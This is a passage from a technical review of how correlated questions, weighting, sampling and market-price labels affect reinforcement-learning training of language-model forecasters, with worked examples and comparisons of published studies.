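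The main test avoids the overlap with training because its events closed from March to May. Results on a second benchmark, FutureX, also improved, from 0.612 to 0.528, but its questions cover the same spring months. Ye and colleagues calculate their intervals for the main benchmark by resampling whole events, so forecasts made on different dates for the same event stay together. The intervals account for having only 230 events, but not for how much the results might have differed in another season.

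Validating on later months would have meant giving up some training or test data. Ye and colleagues could have stopped training in December, removed any training questions that resolved later, and used January and February as a separate validation period. They would have lost at least two of their seven training months. They did choose the checkpoint on later questions for one of the methods they compared with AlphaBet, using 1,000 questions generated from March 2026 news. But March is also part of the test period, so those validation questions may share causes with the test questions.

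Levy's experience suggests that separating the periods may matter less in practice. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, the validation set was the last 128 of the 512 markets in a single training pass. The model forecast each of these before training on it, but all 512 came from the same snapshot of Polymarket. In the note added in October 2026, Levy regrets this and now separates training and validation in time, but writes that in practice this "does not affect results".

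The note gives no figures for this, and the thesis's main experiments wouldn't reveal memorised outcomes because they used market prices instead of resolutions as targets. Similar scores on separated and unseparated validation sets can mean that a model has memorised very little, or that conditions had not yet changed when the later questions resolved. In the second case, a learned tendency would raise both scores.

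## Weighting questions by how much they add

With equal weights, the 600 questions have an effective sample size of 7.4. A trainer can instead keep all 600 and multiply each question's contribution to the update by a weight that is lower for the 400 questions about the election.

### The best weight for a cluster

Suppose every question in cluster g gets the weight w_g, and write D_g = 1 + (m_g − 1)ρ for the cluster's design effect. The variance of the weighted average surprise is

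σ² · Σ m_g w_g² D_g / (Σ m_g w_g)²

Raising w_g a little increases the numerator in proportion to m_g w_g D_g and the total weight in proportion to m_g. The cost in noise of each unit of added weight is therefore proportional to w_g D_g. If this cost were higher in one cluster than in another, moving weight to the cheaper cluster would lower the variance. At the minimum the cost is the same everywhere, so

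w_g ∝ 1 / [1 + (m_g − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0, all questions get equal weight. If ρ is 1, each question in a cluster of m gets a weight of 1/m, so each event has a total weight of 1. For values in between, a cluster's total weight grows with its size but never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ at 0.3, the total is 1 for a single question, 1.54 for a pair and 3.31 for the 400 election questions. Each total is also the cluster's effective size, and under the best weights the effective size of the whole set is the sum of these totals.

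Medical statisticians use similar weights in trials that randomise whole hospitals or villages. *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* weights each cluster's result by the inverse of its variance. Only part of that variance shrinks as the cluster grows, so even a huge cluster gets a limited weight.

For the 600 questions, with ρ = 0.3, the options compare as follows:

| Weighting | Election's share of the total weight | Effective size |
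|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 67% | 7.4 |
| Election questions left out | 0% | 154 |
| Inverse cluster size (1/400 and 1/2) | 1% | 156 |
| Best weights (1/120.7 and 1/1.3) | 2% | 157 |

Almost all of the gain comes from keeping the 400 election questions from outweighing the others. The election questions add only about three to the total.

The best weights require a value for ρ, which trainers can rarely estimate well. If the true value is 0.3, these are the effective sizes a trainer would get by calculating the weights from a different guess:

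| Assumed ρ | Effective size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 35 |
| 0.05 | 127 |
| 0.1 | 151 |
| 0.3 | 157 |
| 1 | 156 |

Overestimating ρ does almost no harm here, but greatly underestimating it wastes most of the data. For this set, inverse-cluster-size weights beat equal weights whenever the true ρ is above about 0.007.

Inverse-cluster-size weights do worse than equal weights when no cluster dominates and correlations are weak. With 50 clusters of 20 questions, 500 unrelated questions, and ρ at 0.05, equal weights give an effective sample size of 918 and the best weights give 1,013, but inverse-cluster-size weights give only 599. Twenty weakly related questions contain much more information than one question, and giving the whole cluster the weight of a single question wastes most of it.

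All these figures are for the average surprise. If positive and negative correlations within an election's cluster cancel out, the formula would leave the weights almost equal. A trainer worried about lucky bets should first reword the questions so that the same winner favours Yes on all of them, then calculate ρ from the reworded questions.

### When groups overlap

A question about the oil price can belong to both an election cluster and a war cluster, so it has no single m. In that case, a trainer can use the weights from which Wang and colleagues calculate the effective size ν*. These weights have the largest possible total, subject to the limit that the weights of all questions sharing a cause add up to at most 1. They can be found by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

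Inverse-cluster-size weights solve this problem when clusters don't overlap. If they do, common software can still solve it quickly, especially if each question depends on only a few causes. Wang and colleagues contrast this with finding the largest set of fully independent examples, for which no efficient general method is known. With their weights, adding data never lowers the guaranteed effective size, because new questions can be given zero weight.

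Marcos López de Prado proposed a different weight for financial data, where the periods that determine two outcomes often overlap. For each moment in an example's period, he takes 1 divided by the number of examples whose periods include that moment. The example's weight is the mean of these fractions, which he calls its average uniqueness. For a forecasting question, the period would run from the forecast date to the resolution date.

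If question A is open in weeks 1 and 2, B in weeks 1 to 4, and C in weeks 3 to 6, then two questions are open in each of the first four weeks and only C is open in the last two. C's average uniqueness over its four weeks is therefore (½ + ½ + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. For the linear program, we can treat each week's news as a cause.

| | Linear program | Average uniqueness | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
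| Weight of A | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Weight of B | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Weight of C | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Effective size if weekly news explains every surprise | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Effective size if the questions are unrelated | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The linear program drops B because B shares weeks with both of the others. This is the right choice if the weekly news fully determines the outcomes and each week a question is open counts equally. If the questions are unrelated, dropping B wastes a third of the data. Average uniqueness loses little when the questions are unrelated, but it doesn't help much when they are strongly linked.

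Average uniqueness also treats all questions open in the same week as overlapping, whatever their subject. That is reasonable for trades in one share, but not for a football match and an interest-rate decision. A trainer would have to calculate average uniqueness separately for each group of related questions.

A trainer with a full table of covariances between questions could calculate exactly which weights minimise the variance. When weekly news explains everything, B's weight would be about −0.8. A negative weight would reward the policy for forecasting B badly, so the calculation must rule out weights below zero.

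Frongillo and colleagues apply one discount to every question when choosing among forecasters. Their method picks each forecaster with probability proportional to exp(η × total score). It sets η to ε/(80b), where b is the largest block size and ε is the acceptable loss of accuracy, so doubling the block size halves the influence of every score. A trainer could choose among checkpoints this way, so that a narrow lead wouldn't determine the choice. But for three checkpoints, with ε at 0.05 and a 5% risk of failure, the accuracy guarantee requires nearly a million events even if they are independent.

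### What Metaculus does

Metaculus lowers the weight of some correlated questions in its tournaments for AI forecasting bots. When it proposed the method in 2024, it gave the example of 15 questions about which countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox. If the virus spreads, many of them resolve Yes, but forecasting the differences between countries still takes some skill. The set should therefore count for more than one question and fewer than 15.

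The proposal gives a question a weight of ½ the second time a tournament asks it, ⅓ the third time, and so on. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a number will exceed several thresholds, each gets

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Three questions get a weight of ½ each, for a total of 1.5, and 64 questions on which team will win a basketball championship get a total weight of about six. For questions that are merely similar, Metaculus relied on judgement. About 60% of the questions in its analysis got weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and the rest got a weight of 1.

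This formula matches the best weights if the correlation is 0.5 for a group of three, 0.3 for a group of six and 0.16 for a group of 64. A fixed ρ would cap a group's total weight, but under Metaculus's formula the total keeps growing slowly as the group gets larger. On the 600-question set, the formula would give an effective size of 137, achieving most of the possible gain without any estimate of ρ.

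In that tournament the weights changed the rankings considerably. One bot rose from 13th to 6th, partly because its three poor forecasts on geomagnetic storms now counted as 1.5 questions. Another, with more than 100 forecasts, fell from 18th to 36th. The effect was much smaller in the spring 2026 tournament, which had 297 scored questions. Metaculus found that removing the weights there would keep the same top ten and only swap the bots in 8th and 10th.

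Neither result shows that weighting produces a more accurate ranking. A better test would be to compare how closely the weighted and unweighted rankings predict the bots' scores in the next tournament.

Evidence from training is weaker still. The published descriptions of the training methods covered so far include no per-event weights and no comparison of weighted with unweighted training. The gains in effective sample size have been calculated, but nobody appears to have shown that they produce a better forecaster. A simple first test would be to train twice on the same questions with the same procedure, changing only the weights.

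### Weights that depend on the outcome

Multiplying a proper scoring rule by a fixed positive weight keeps it proper, because the same forecast still has the highest expected score. The weight can depend on anything known at the forecast date, such as the question's wording or its cluster. It must not depend on the outcome. It also must not depend on the forecast in the rollout, because the policy could then raise its reward by changing the weight.

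Suppose a question has weight a if it resolves Yes and b if it resolves No. Under the Brier or log score, the forecast with the highest expected reward is no longer the true probability q but

aq / [aq + b(1 − q)]

If Yes outcomes count double, an event with a 20% chance gets a forecast of 33%. Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO distorts forecasts in the same way, because the standard deviation depends on the outcome.

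*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) used simulated data to show that scoring only extreme outcomes can favor a worse forecaster. One forecaster made the best possible prediction of a number, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to that prediction every time. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, compared with 0.67 for the good forecaster. But when the researchers scored only the largest 5% of outcomes, giving the rest a weight of zero, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

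Using questions as soon as they resolve also selects them by outcome, as with the Sudan question that could only resolve early as Yes. In an example from Metaculus, 100 events each have a 20% chance of happening within ten years. After one year, only the questions whose events have happened are resolved, so a forecaster who says 50% on everything outscores one who correctly says 20%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says that, for the same reason, the days within a question's lifetime need equal weights or weights decided in advance.

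Outcomes can also influence weights through how a trainer finds clusters. Suppose the underdog in an election has a 30% chance of winning, and the trainer finds clusters by looking for correlated errors. If the underdog wins, forecasts on hundreds of questions miss in the same direction, so the trainer finds a large cluster and cuts its weight to a tenth. If the favourite wins, the errors are smaller, the trainer finds no cluster, and the questions keep their full weight. Over many such elections, the policy would score best with a forecast of 0.03/(0.03 + 0.7), or about 4%, for the underdog. A trainer can avoid this by grouping questions using only what was known at the forecast date, estimating ρ from other events, and fixing the weights before looking at the outcomes.

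### When events that happen produce more questions

Even the number of questions in a cluster can depend on the outcome. A strike that goes ahead produces weeks of news coverage, so software that writes questions from articles will produce many about it, but it may produce only one about a strike that unions call off. Statisticians call this informative cluster size. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* gives the example of dental studies, where each patient is a cluster of teeth and missing teeth can indicate how healthy the remaining ones are.

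Suppose a dataset covers 100 labour disputes, each with a 20% chance of a strike, and 20 of them lead to strikes. Each strike produces ten questions that resolve Yes, and each of the other 80 disputes produces one question that resolves No. The number of questions a dispute will produce isn't known at the forecast date, so the policy learns the weighted frequency of Yes resolutions across all the questions.

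| Weighting | Weighted share of Yes |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 71% |
| Best weights for ρ = 0.3 | 40% |
| Inverse cluster size | 20% |

Only inverse-cluster-size weights recover the true rate. A strike leads to more questions, so these weights depend on the outcome, but in a way that exactly cancels the extra questions. Variance-minimising weights assume that cluster size is unrelated to the outcome, so they correct only part of the bias. *How Should Parallel Cluster Randomized Trials With a Baseline Period be Analyzed?* finds a related effect in medical trials, where weights that depend on cluster size and ρ can change which average a model estimates. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* suggests using the more efficient methods only when there is a strong prior reason to think that cluster size is not informative.

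Trainers will rarely have such a reason for questions generated from later news, so giving each event equal weight is safer. Markets that a platform listed before the forecast date are different, because their number can't depend on what happened afterwards.

Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg proposed another solution, within-cluster resampling, in 2001. A researcher draws one member at random from each cluster, fits a model to that sample, repeats the process many times and averages the results. According to *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, weighting by inverse cluster size gives equivalent results in large samples and needs less computation. The difference would be very large for a language model, since each repetition of resampling would be a full training run.

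No weighting method can restore events that produced no questions. If 40 of the 80 disputes without a strike never made the news, the dataset contains 20 disputes with a strike and 40 without, and even inverse-cluster-size weights give a Yes rate of 33%.

### Which questions the policy learns to answer

Weights also determine which questions matter most in training. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a set of guidelines for medical trials, distinguishes the average effect on individuals from the average effect on clusters, such as hospitals. A treatment that works only in large hospitals can look good on the first measure and poor on the second. Similarly, a policy trained with equal weight on each question learns mainly to answer questions about big events, while equal weight on each event favours the many smaller ones. The guidelines also allow equal weights for periods of time, which a trainer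 could use to stop a busy month, such as November 2024, from dominating a dataset.

If users will mostly ask about elections, reducing the election's share from 67% to 2% seems to train the policy for the wrong task. The variance formula doesn't include this mismatch because it is based on the assumption that the same correction is right for every question.

Suppose the policy's forecasts in the 600-question set are 0.10 too low on election questions and correct on the rest, for an average shortfall of 0.067 across all the questions. With the best weights, the expected estimate of this shortfall is only 0.002. But if every question has a 50% chance of Yes, the equally weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.18, far larger than the shortfall itself. The typical error of the weighted estimate, including its bias, is about 0.08.

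The weighted estimate is therefore more accurate even for a trainer who cares equally about all 600 questions. Equal weights would be more accurate only if the shortfalls on election questions and other questions differed by more than about 0.28. A trainer who needs a policy that is good at elections gains little from giving one election more weight, and would gain more from adding questions about other elections.

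### Keeping the weights through the update

Several common training steps can weaken or remove the weights. The simplest example is dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO. If a trainer multiplies all the rewards for a question by 1/400, their standard deviation also shrinks by a factor of 400, and the division cancels the weight exactly. The trainer has to apply the weight to the advantages after the division instead. Subtracting the group mean preserves the weight.

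The same cancellation can happen across a batch, the group of questions used for one update. If every question in the batch is about the election and the software divides the weighted loss by the batch's total weight, the election questions get their full influence back. Dividing by the same constant for every batch avoids this. Gradient clipping, which shrinks any update above a maximum size, can also erase part of the difference between a weighted batch and an unweighted one.

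Adam, an optimizer widely used to train language models, divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. When gradients stay small for long enough, the average shrinks too, and the steps return to their usual size. How quickly this happens depends on a setting called β₂, the share of the old average that Adam keeps at each step.

Suppose all 400 election questions, each with a weight of 1/400, arrive in 100 consecutive batches of four after a long run of questions with a weight of 1, and the gradients would otherwise have been the same size. With β₂ at 0.999, Adam's last step on the election questions is only about 5% larger than intended, but with β₂ at 0.95 it is about 13 times too large. Training in date order makes such runs more likely, since questions about one election tend to have similar forecast dates. If the trainer mixes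 election questions with others in each batch, Adam rescales them all together and they keep their relative weights.

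## Choosing, ordering and adding questions

A trainer who weights the 600 questions still has to generate rollouts for all of them. Two thirds of that work goes into election questions, which get only about 2% of the weight. The rollouts take a lot of compute when the model searches and reads before it answers. One 120-step AlphaBet run by Ye and colleagues took about 62 hours on 136 high-end graphics processors. The trainer could instead leave out most of the election questions.

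### A cap on each event

The simplest rule is to keep at most a fixed number of questions from each event, chosen at random, and to weight the remaining questions equally. For the 600-question set, with ρ at 0.3, different caps give these effective sizes:

| Most questions per event | Questions left | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 2 | 202 | 155 |
| 5 | 205 | 155 |
| 20 | 220 | 123 |
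| 50 | 250 | 60 |
| No cap | 600 | 7.4 |

The best weights gave 157, so a cap between two and five achieves almost the same result with about a third of the rollouts.

A cap wastes more information when clusters are moderate in size and weakly correlated. In the earlier set of 50 clusters of 20 questions and 500 unrelated questions, with ρ at 0.05, a cap of five questions per cluster lowers the effective size from 918 to 703, while the best weights raise it to 1,013. Discarding questions can also remove information that doesn't depend on the shared cause, such as how often policies of a certain kind pass.

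If later news determined how many questions each event produced, the cap on questions per event has to be one. In the example of 100 labour disputes, a cap of one leaves 20 questions that resolve Yes and 80 that resolve No, which matches the true rate of 20%. A cap of two leaves 40 that resolve Yes and 80 that resolve No, which raises the rate to a third.

The choice of question must not depend on the outcome either. Chandak and colleagues had a language model pick the best valid question from each article, preferring questions with clear, unique answers. The model could see the answers, so its choices may have favoured some kinds of outcome. Choosing at random among the valid questions avoids this risk.

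### Drawing the event before the question

Another rule is to draw an event uniformly at random and then draw one of its questions. A question in a cluster of m is then m times less likely to be drawn than the only question about an event. On average, this has the same effect as inverse-cluster-size weights. In 600 draws from the example set, the election would come up about six times instead of 400.

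The other 594 draws would come from 200 questions, so each would appear about three times, which makes memorisation more likely. A trainer who forbids repeats uses up the smaller events after two rounds and has only election questions left. Stopping after those two rounds gives the same result as a cap of two questions per event.

Random draws also add some noise. The average surprise over 600 draws has an effective size of about 124, compared with 156 for inverse-cluster-size weights on the full set. But every question in a batch has its normal weight, so dividing by the standard deviation or using Adam can't undo the correction.

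### Spreading a cluster over batches

Trainers can also keep every question and change only the order in which the model trains on them. Suppose 1,024 questions fill 32 batches of 32, the batch size in *Future-as-Label*. Of these questions, 32 are about one event, with a ρ of 0.3, and the others are unrelated. The table gives the variance of the summed surprises, in units of σ².

| | Event's questions in one batch | One of them in each batch |
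|---|---|---|
| Noisiest batch | 330 | 32 |
| Every other batch | 32 | 32 |
| All batches together | 1,322 | 1,322 |

Spreading the questions out replaces one very noisy update with 32 small ones. The model still drifts as far in total, because the same 32 surprises enter the training run and tend to push it in the same direction.

This calculation assumes that all updates have the same step size and that the weights change little between them. Gradient clipping breaks the first assumption. Turtel and colleagues shrank any update whose gradient norm exceeded 1. Such a limit can shrink one large update from a correlated batch but may leave 32 small updates unchanged, so spreading a cluster out could increase the total drift.

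Spreading the questions about one event over several batches also lets the model memorise the event's result from the first few questions and apply it to the rest. If the questions are all in a single batch, the model answers every one before any outcome changes its weights. AlphaBet's procedure would allow this on a larger scale, because it collects 2,048 rollouts on 128 question-date pairs before it starts updating the model. A trainer could put all the questions about one event into the same collection, together with questions about many other events, and limit the event's total influence by capping or weighting its questions.

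The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, can also give some events more influence than others. AlphaBet keeps it constant. When Ye and colleagues reproduced the method of Chandak and colleagues for comparison, they lowered it to zero along a cosine curve. If questions were taken in date order under that schedule, the first tenth would get about 20% of the total step size and the last tenth about 0.2%, so the most recent events would have very little influence.

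In the only reported comparison of question orders, Chandak and colleagues saw no notable difference between sorting questions by resolution date and shuffling them. They made decisions like this using 207 validation questions from one newspaper in one month. The standard error of an accuracy figure on so few questions is about three percentage points, so they could have missed a modest difference.

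### The sequential bootstrap

A bootstrap sample is a random selection from a dataset in which the same example can appear more than once. When outcomes depend on overlapping periods, such a sample often contains several examples that are nearly redundant. López de Prado's sequential bootstrap reduces the overlap by changing the odds after each draw:

1. Draw the first question, with equal chances for all.
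2. For each week in a question's period, calculate 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of questions already drawn that were open that week. Average the results over the question's weeks.
3. Draw the next question with chances proportional to these averages, and return to step 2.

In the earlier example, question A is open in weeks 1 and 2, B in weeks 1 to 4, and C in weeks 3 to 6. If the first draw is A, the averages are 0.5 for A, 0.75 for B and 1 for C, so their chances in the second draw are 22%, 33% and 44%. If C is drawn next, A and C together cover each of the six weeks exactly once, so all three averages are 0.5 and the chances are equal again.

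López de Prado designed the method for techniques that train many small models on different samples and average their predictions. A language model usually has only one training run, so there is nothing to average, and drawing a question twice would encourage memorisation. A trainer could instead forbid repeats and take questions in the order drawn until the budget runs out. In the example, A and C, the pair that the linear program selected, would often come first.

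The method reduces overlap but doesn't cap it, so a busy month can still supply most of the sample. Like average uniqueness, it needs to run separately on each group of related questions.

### What a larger set buys

None of these rules adds new outcomes. Generating more questions from the news does, but each addition brings fewer of them. Suppose a year's news contains 5,000 independent stories, each question is equally likely to be about any of them, and ρ is 0.3 for questions about the same story.

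| Questions | Stories covered | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,161 | 3,800 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 12,500 |
| 500,000 | 5,000 | 16,100 |

The first tenfold increase roughly triples the effective size, and the second raises it by less than a third. The effective size cannot exceed 5,000/0.3, or about 16,700. Returns would fall sooner with real news, because a few stories get much of the coverage.

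Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 Polymarket questions using ReMax, a relative of GRPO that subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group's mean. The model had a Brier score of 0.199 on the test questions, with a 95% interval from 0.187 to 0.211. They then added 100,000 automatically generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. The score improved to 0.190, with an interval from 0.178 to 0.203.

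The improvement of 0.009 could come from the extra questions or from combining forecasts. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues found that taking the median of seven forecasts from an untrained model improved the Brier score by 0.008 on questions from Metaculus and worsened it by 0.005 on generated ones, so combining forecasts could account for nearly all of the improvement or none of it. A second model trained on the larger set, with a form of GRPO and apparently without combining forecasts, scored 0.192. This suggests that the extra questions helped, but it is hard to say how much because the training method also changed and penalties for gibberish were added. The intervals treat the 1,265 test questions as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

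Across experiments, too, the number of questions is a poor guide to the improvement. The *Future-as-Label* training used only 5,120 questions, each once, and lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score on the Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179. That reduction of 0.068 is much larger than the 0.025 from 110,000 questions and seven forecasts, although the models and test questions were different.

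Chandak and colleagues provide the best evidence that more questions help. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on different-sized subsets of their 52,183 questions and chose the best checkpoint for each size. Accuracy and Brier score kept improving as the subsets grew, and the model eventually matched or beat much larger and newer ones.

They chose this model because it had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect general skills, such as reasoning before answering and stating a sensible confidence, which a model can learn from many questions about few events. A larger subset also contains more events as well as more questions. To separate the effects of question count and event count, a trainer could use 10,000 questions in each of two runs, drawn from 1,000 events in one and 10,000 in the other. None of these papers makes that comparison.

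Their filtering experiment shows that a smaller set can be better. They trained Qwen3-8B on three versions of the data:

| Training data | Result |
|---|---|
| 30,000 questions, unfiltered | Worse than before training |
| 30,000 questions, leaked answers removed | Better than before training |
| 10,000 questions, all filters | Better still, in a third of the steps |

The full set of filters removes invalid questions and keeps only one question per article, so the gain may come partly from less repetition. The source could also explain the gain, since all 10,000 fully filtered questions came from *Forbes*.

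### One event on several dates

Usable events can be scarce even on a large platform, which makes it attractive to ask about each event more than once. For *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye and colleagues started with 13,671 events in the training period and had 1,338 left after filtering.

AlphaBet's training set does this with 1,028 events, so each outcome is used to score 3.86 forecasts on average. AlphaBet's comparison with single-date training is the strongest evidence for correlated questions, because both models learned from the same events. For the single-date model, Ye and colleagues divided the events evenly into early, middle and late groups and picked one random date from the matching third of each event's schedule. The date stayed fixed throughout training. The table gives Brier scores on the two test sets.

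| Training | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| One date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |

The extra dates account for 40% of the total improvement on Forecast-Dojo but only 14% on FutureX. This may be because of how far ahead the models had to forecast. They made all the FutureX forecasts within about a week of the close, and extra dates also helped only a little on Forecast-Dojo for short-range forecasts.

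Forecasting the same event on extra dates can help, even though it adds no outcomes, because the available evidence differs between dates. Suppose an event has a 50% chance in March, and news raises that to 90% by May. If the event happens, both forecasts are scored against the same Yes, even though they should have been different. Across many events, the model can learn that outcomes split evenly after evidence like March's and are mostly Yes after evidence like May's. A model trained on only one date per event sees just one of these kinds of evidence for each event. The outcome is also less noisy relative to the later forecast, with a variance of 0.09 around it instead of 0.25.

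The model can also find and read different articles on each date. A version of AlphaBet that carried notes from one date to the next did no better, scoring 0.630 on Forecast-Dojo, so the benefit doesn't seem to require the model to remember its earlier forecasts.

AlphaBet shows that a few correlated questions per event can be useful when there are about a thousand events. No event in AlphaBet has more than ten dates, so none supplies more than about 0.25% of the training examples. The 400 questions about one election make up 67% of the 600-question set, so AlphaBet's result doesn't justify adding them.

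### AlphaBet and 52,183 questions from the news

Ye and colleagues also compared AlphaBet with training on generated questions. They used Chandak and colleagues' method to generate 52,183 questions from five news outlets, covering the same months as AlphaBet's data, and trained the same base model on them. The trained model scored 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo, worse than the untrained model's 0.731. On FutureX, training improved the score from 0.612 to 0.583, but AlphaBet still did better.

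AlphaBet therefore won with about a thirteenth as many training examples. Extra dates can't be the main reason, because the single-date model also won, with only 1,028 examples. The two methods differ in several other ways:

- The model trained on news questions got up to five fixed passages, all more than 30 days older than the resolution. It never practised searching, and in the test it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model.
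- It gave one answer and a confidence. To calculate the Brier score, the researchers spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options, of which there were about seven on average. This penalises a model that knows which alternatives are likely but has no way to report it.
- AlphaBet trained on questions from Polymarket, as in the Forecast-Dojo test. The other model trained on questions without a list of options.

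The comparison shows that having many questions doesn't make up for training on a different task. It provides little evidence on whether the news questions contained too few independent events.

### More countries and more subjects

The most direct way to add independent outcomes is to ask about unrelated events. Thirteen questions on each of 30 elections in different countries, with a ρ of 0.3 within each election and none between them, are equivalent to about 85 independent questions, while 400 questions on one election with the same ρ are equivalent to 3.3. Lee and colleagues suggest drawing on health, climate and economic databases as well as prediction markets. They also propose questions about scientific papers, about 20,000 of which appear each month on one preprint server.

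Large databases can have the same problem as large news archives. Lee and colleagues expect economic databases to supply hundreds of thousands of questions or more, but many indicators rise and fall with the world economy. They recommend measuring the correlations between events and sampling to keep them low across the dataset, but don't specify or test a procedure.

The main drawback is that skills may not transfer. Elections in other countries have different parties, rules and issues, and Lee and colleagues warn that it is hard to generalise from one election to another. A change of question format can also matter. Chandak and colleagues found that training only on open questions did not improve forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus, so they added 2,000 yes/no questions to their final training set. Evidence can also be harder to find. AlphaBet's archive contains only English-language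 articles, so a model relying on it would be poorly informed about many local elections.

### Older models and half-forgotten events

A longer span of history would add more elections, wars and economic cycles. Starting from an older model would provide that span, but the model would be a weaker forecaster. A trainer could still use it for research, such as testing whether learning from five years of events works better than learning from one, and then apply the answer to a newer model.

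Lee and colleagues also suggest using events from before the cutoff that the model hasn't memorized well. A model may have learned two facts separately without having learned how they compare. They cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) on predicting which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. Systems not trained on this task did no better than chance, even though they had learned about the individual papers. After training on 7,000 pairs, a model was right on 77% of 1,500 pairs from after its cutoff.

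The trainer has to check that the model can't recall the answers. Stock prices would be risky, since GPT-5.6 Luna remembered the direction of many price movements from 2022. Comparisons also quickly produce correlated questions. One hundred papers can be paired in 4,950 ways, but there are only 100 results. If every ordering of the papers is equally likely, the surprises on "Will A beat B?" and "Will A beat C?" have a correlation of 1/3. Lee and colleagues say it is an open question whether training on such events improves forecasting in general.

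### Invented outcomes

Real history contains only one result for each election. Lee and colleagues propose generating alternative results, mainly to stop models from relying on memory. In their example, a rocket launch that succeeded in March 2024 fails instead. The trainer picks an earlier date when the result was still uncertain, keeps the real news up to that date, and has a language model write articles about events leading to the failure. The forecasting model then answers as of a date after the two histories diverge, so it has to use the articles it finds.

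Generating invented events is the only method here that could provide more than one outcome for the same event. A trainer could generate many versions of the 2024 election with different winners, so a model that always favored one candidate would no longer be rewarded every time. But someone has to decide how often each candidate wins. Lee and colleagues would use a model's own probability estimates to keep the invented events from distorting the overall frequencies. If that model gives a candidate a 60% chance when the true chance was 70%, the forecasting model will learn 60%, however many elections the trainer generates. Generated articles may also contain stylistic clues that they are invented, so Lee and colleagues recommend checking them against real news for style and consistency.

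Fully simulated events need no estimate. A program can set a probability, draw an outcome from it and repeat this as often as needed, as Bereket and Leskovec did with their 10,000 artificial questions. Because the outcomes are independent and the right forecast is known exactly, such data are suitable for teaching a model to report probabilities honestly, but they contain no information about how often governments fall or strikes are called off.

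## Changing what is scored

Weighting and sampling change how much each question counts, but they don't reduce the role of chance in any single outcome. To make the reward depend less on chance, a trainer has to change how it is calculated, for example by comparing forecasts with market prices instead of outcomes.

### Market prices as labels

Traders set prices in September without knowing who will win in November, so a model trained to match September prices gains nothing from guessing the winner. When the model is scored against the price m instead of the outcome y, the noise in the policy gradient for the Brier score comes from the market's error, m − q, instead of the surprise, y − q, where q is the true probability.

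Lee and colleagues compared prices and outcomes in a simulation. In their example, a spacecraft launch is planned for March, and its chance of success depends on whether a test in February passes. Simulated traders estimate that chance in December and again after the test, with one error that they all share and another that varies with who takes part. Lee and colleagues then estimated the true December probability from N similar events by averaging the December prices, the prices after the test, or the outcomes.

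December prices gave the best estimate when N was small, and outcomes did when N was large. Prices after the test fell in between, and were sometimes best for moderate N if traders had misjudged the test's chances. Outcomes needed fewer events to give the better estimate when the traders' shared error was larger. The simulation didn't involve training a model.

For events with a 50% chance, the average of N independent outcomes is typically off by 0.5/√N. If market prices are always 0.05 too high, the average outcome becomes more accurate than the prices after about 100 independent events. In the shared-coin example, the average outcome from one flip is off by about 1/6, however many questions there are. If the market wrongly gives heads a 60% chance, its prices are 0.533, which is off by only 0.033.

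A trainer can also mix the market price m and the outcome y in one label, λm + (1 − λ)y. If each coin has hundreds of questions and the market's prices are always 0.033 too high, the λ that minimises the typical error is 96% with one coin and 33% with 50 coins. The mixed label makes the reward improper unless the price is right, because the forecast with the highest expected reward lies between the price and the true probability.

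*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes training targets of this kind, which combine a deal's outcome with the market-implied probability seven days after the forecast. The market probability has a weight of 0.3 when the companies announce the deal and falls to a weight of zero as the deal approaches resolution. Even with a perfect market probability, a weight of 0.3 would remove only 30% of the luck in the label. In the shared-coin example, that weight would raise the limit on the effective sample size from 9 to about 18.

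Lee and colleagues describe another mixture, which Danny Halawi and colleagues used in 2024. A forecast counts as correct if it lies within 15 percentage points of the market price, on the side of the outcome. If the price is 60% and the question resolves Yes, any forecast from 60% to 75% is correct. This would be a poor reward for reinforcement learning, because a forecast equal to the price would be correct whatever the outcome.

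### What training on prices achieved

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy trained small Qwen2.5 models on the current prices of 512 Polymarket questions. The table gives each model's expected log score if the prices were the true probabilities. Higher is better, and even a perfect copy of the prices would score below zero.

| Model | Before training | After training |
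|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | −0.62 | – |

After training, the small models matched the market more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Their final scores didn't depend on model size, and Levy suspects that the short news summaries in the prompts limited them all. With longer summaries, Claude improved more than the trained models.

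A few hundred questions were therefore enough to teach a model to approximate prices. The models may not have become better at predicting events, since Levy also measured their success against prices. Levy's models trained on outcomes settled on 50% forecasts, but the comparison is weak because they had different questions and sources of information. A fair test would use the same questions to train one model on prices and another on outcomes, then score both on later outcomes.

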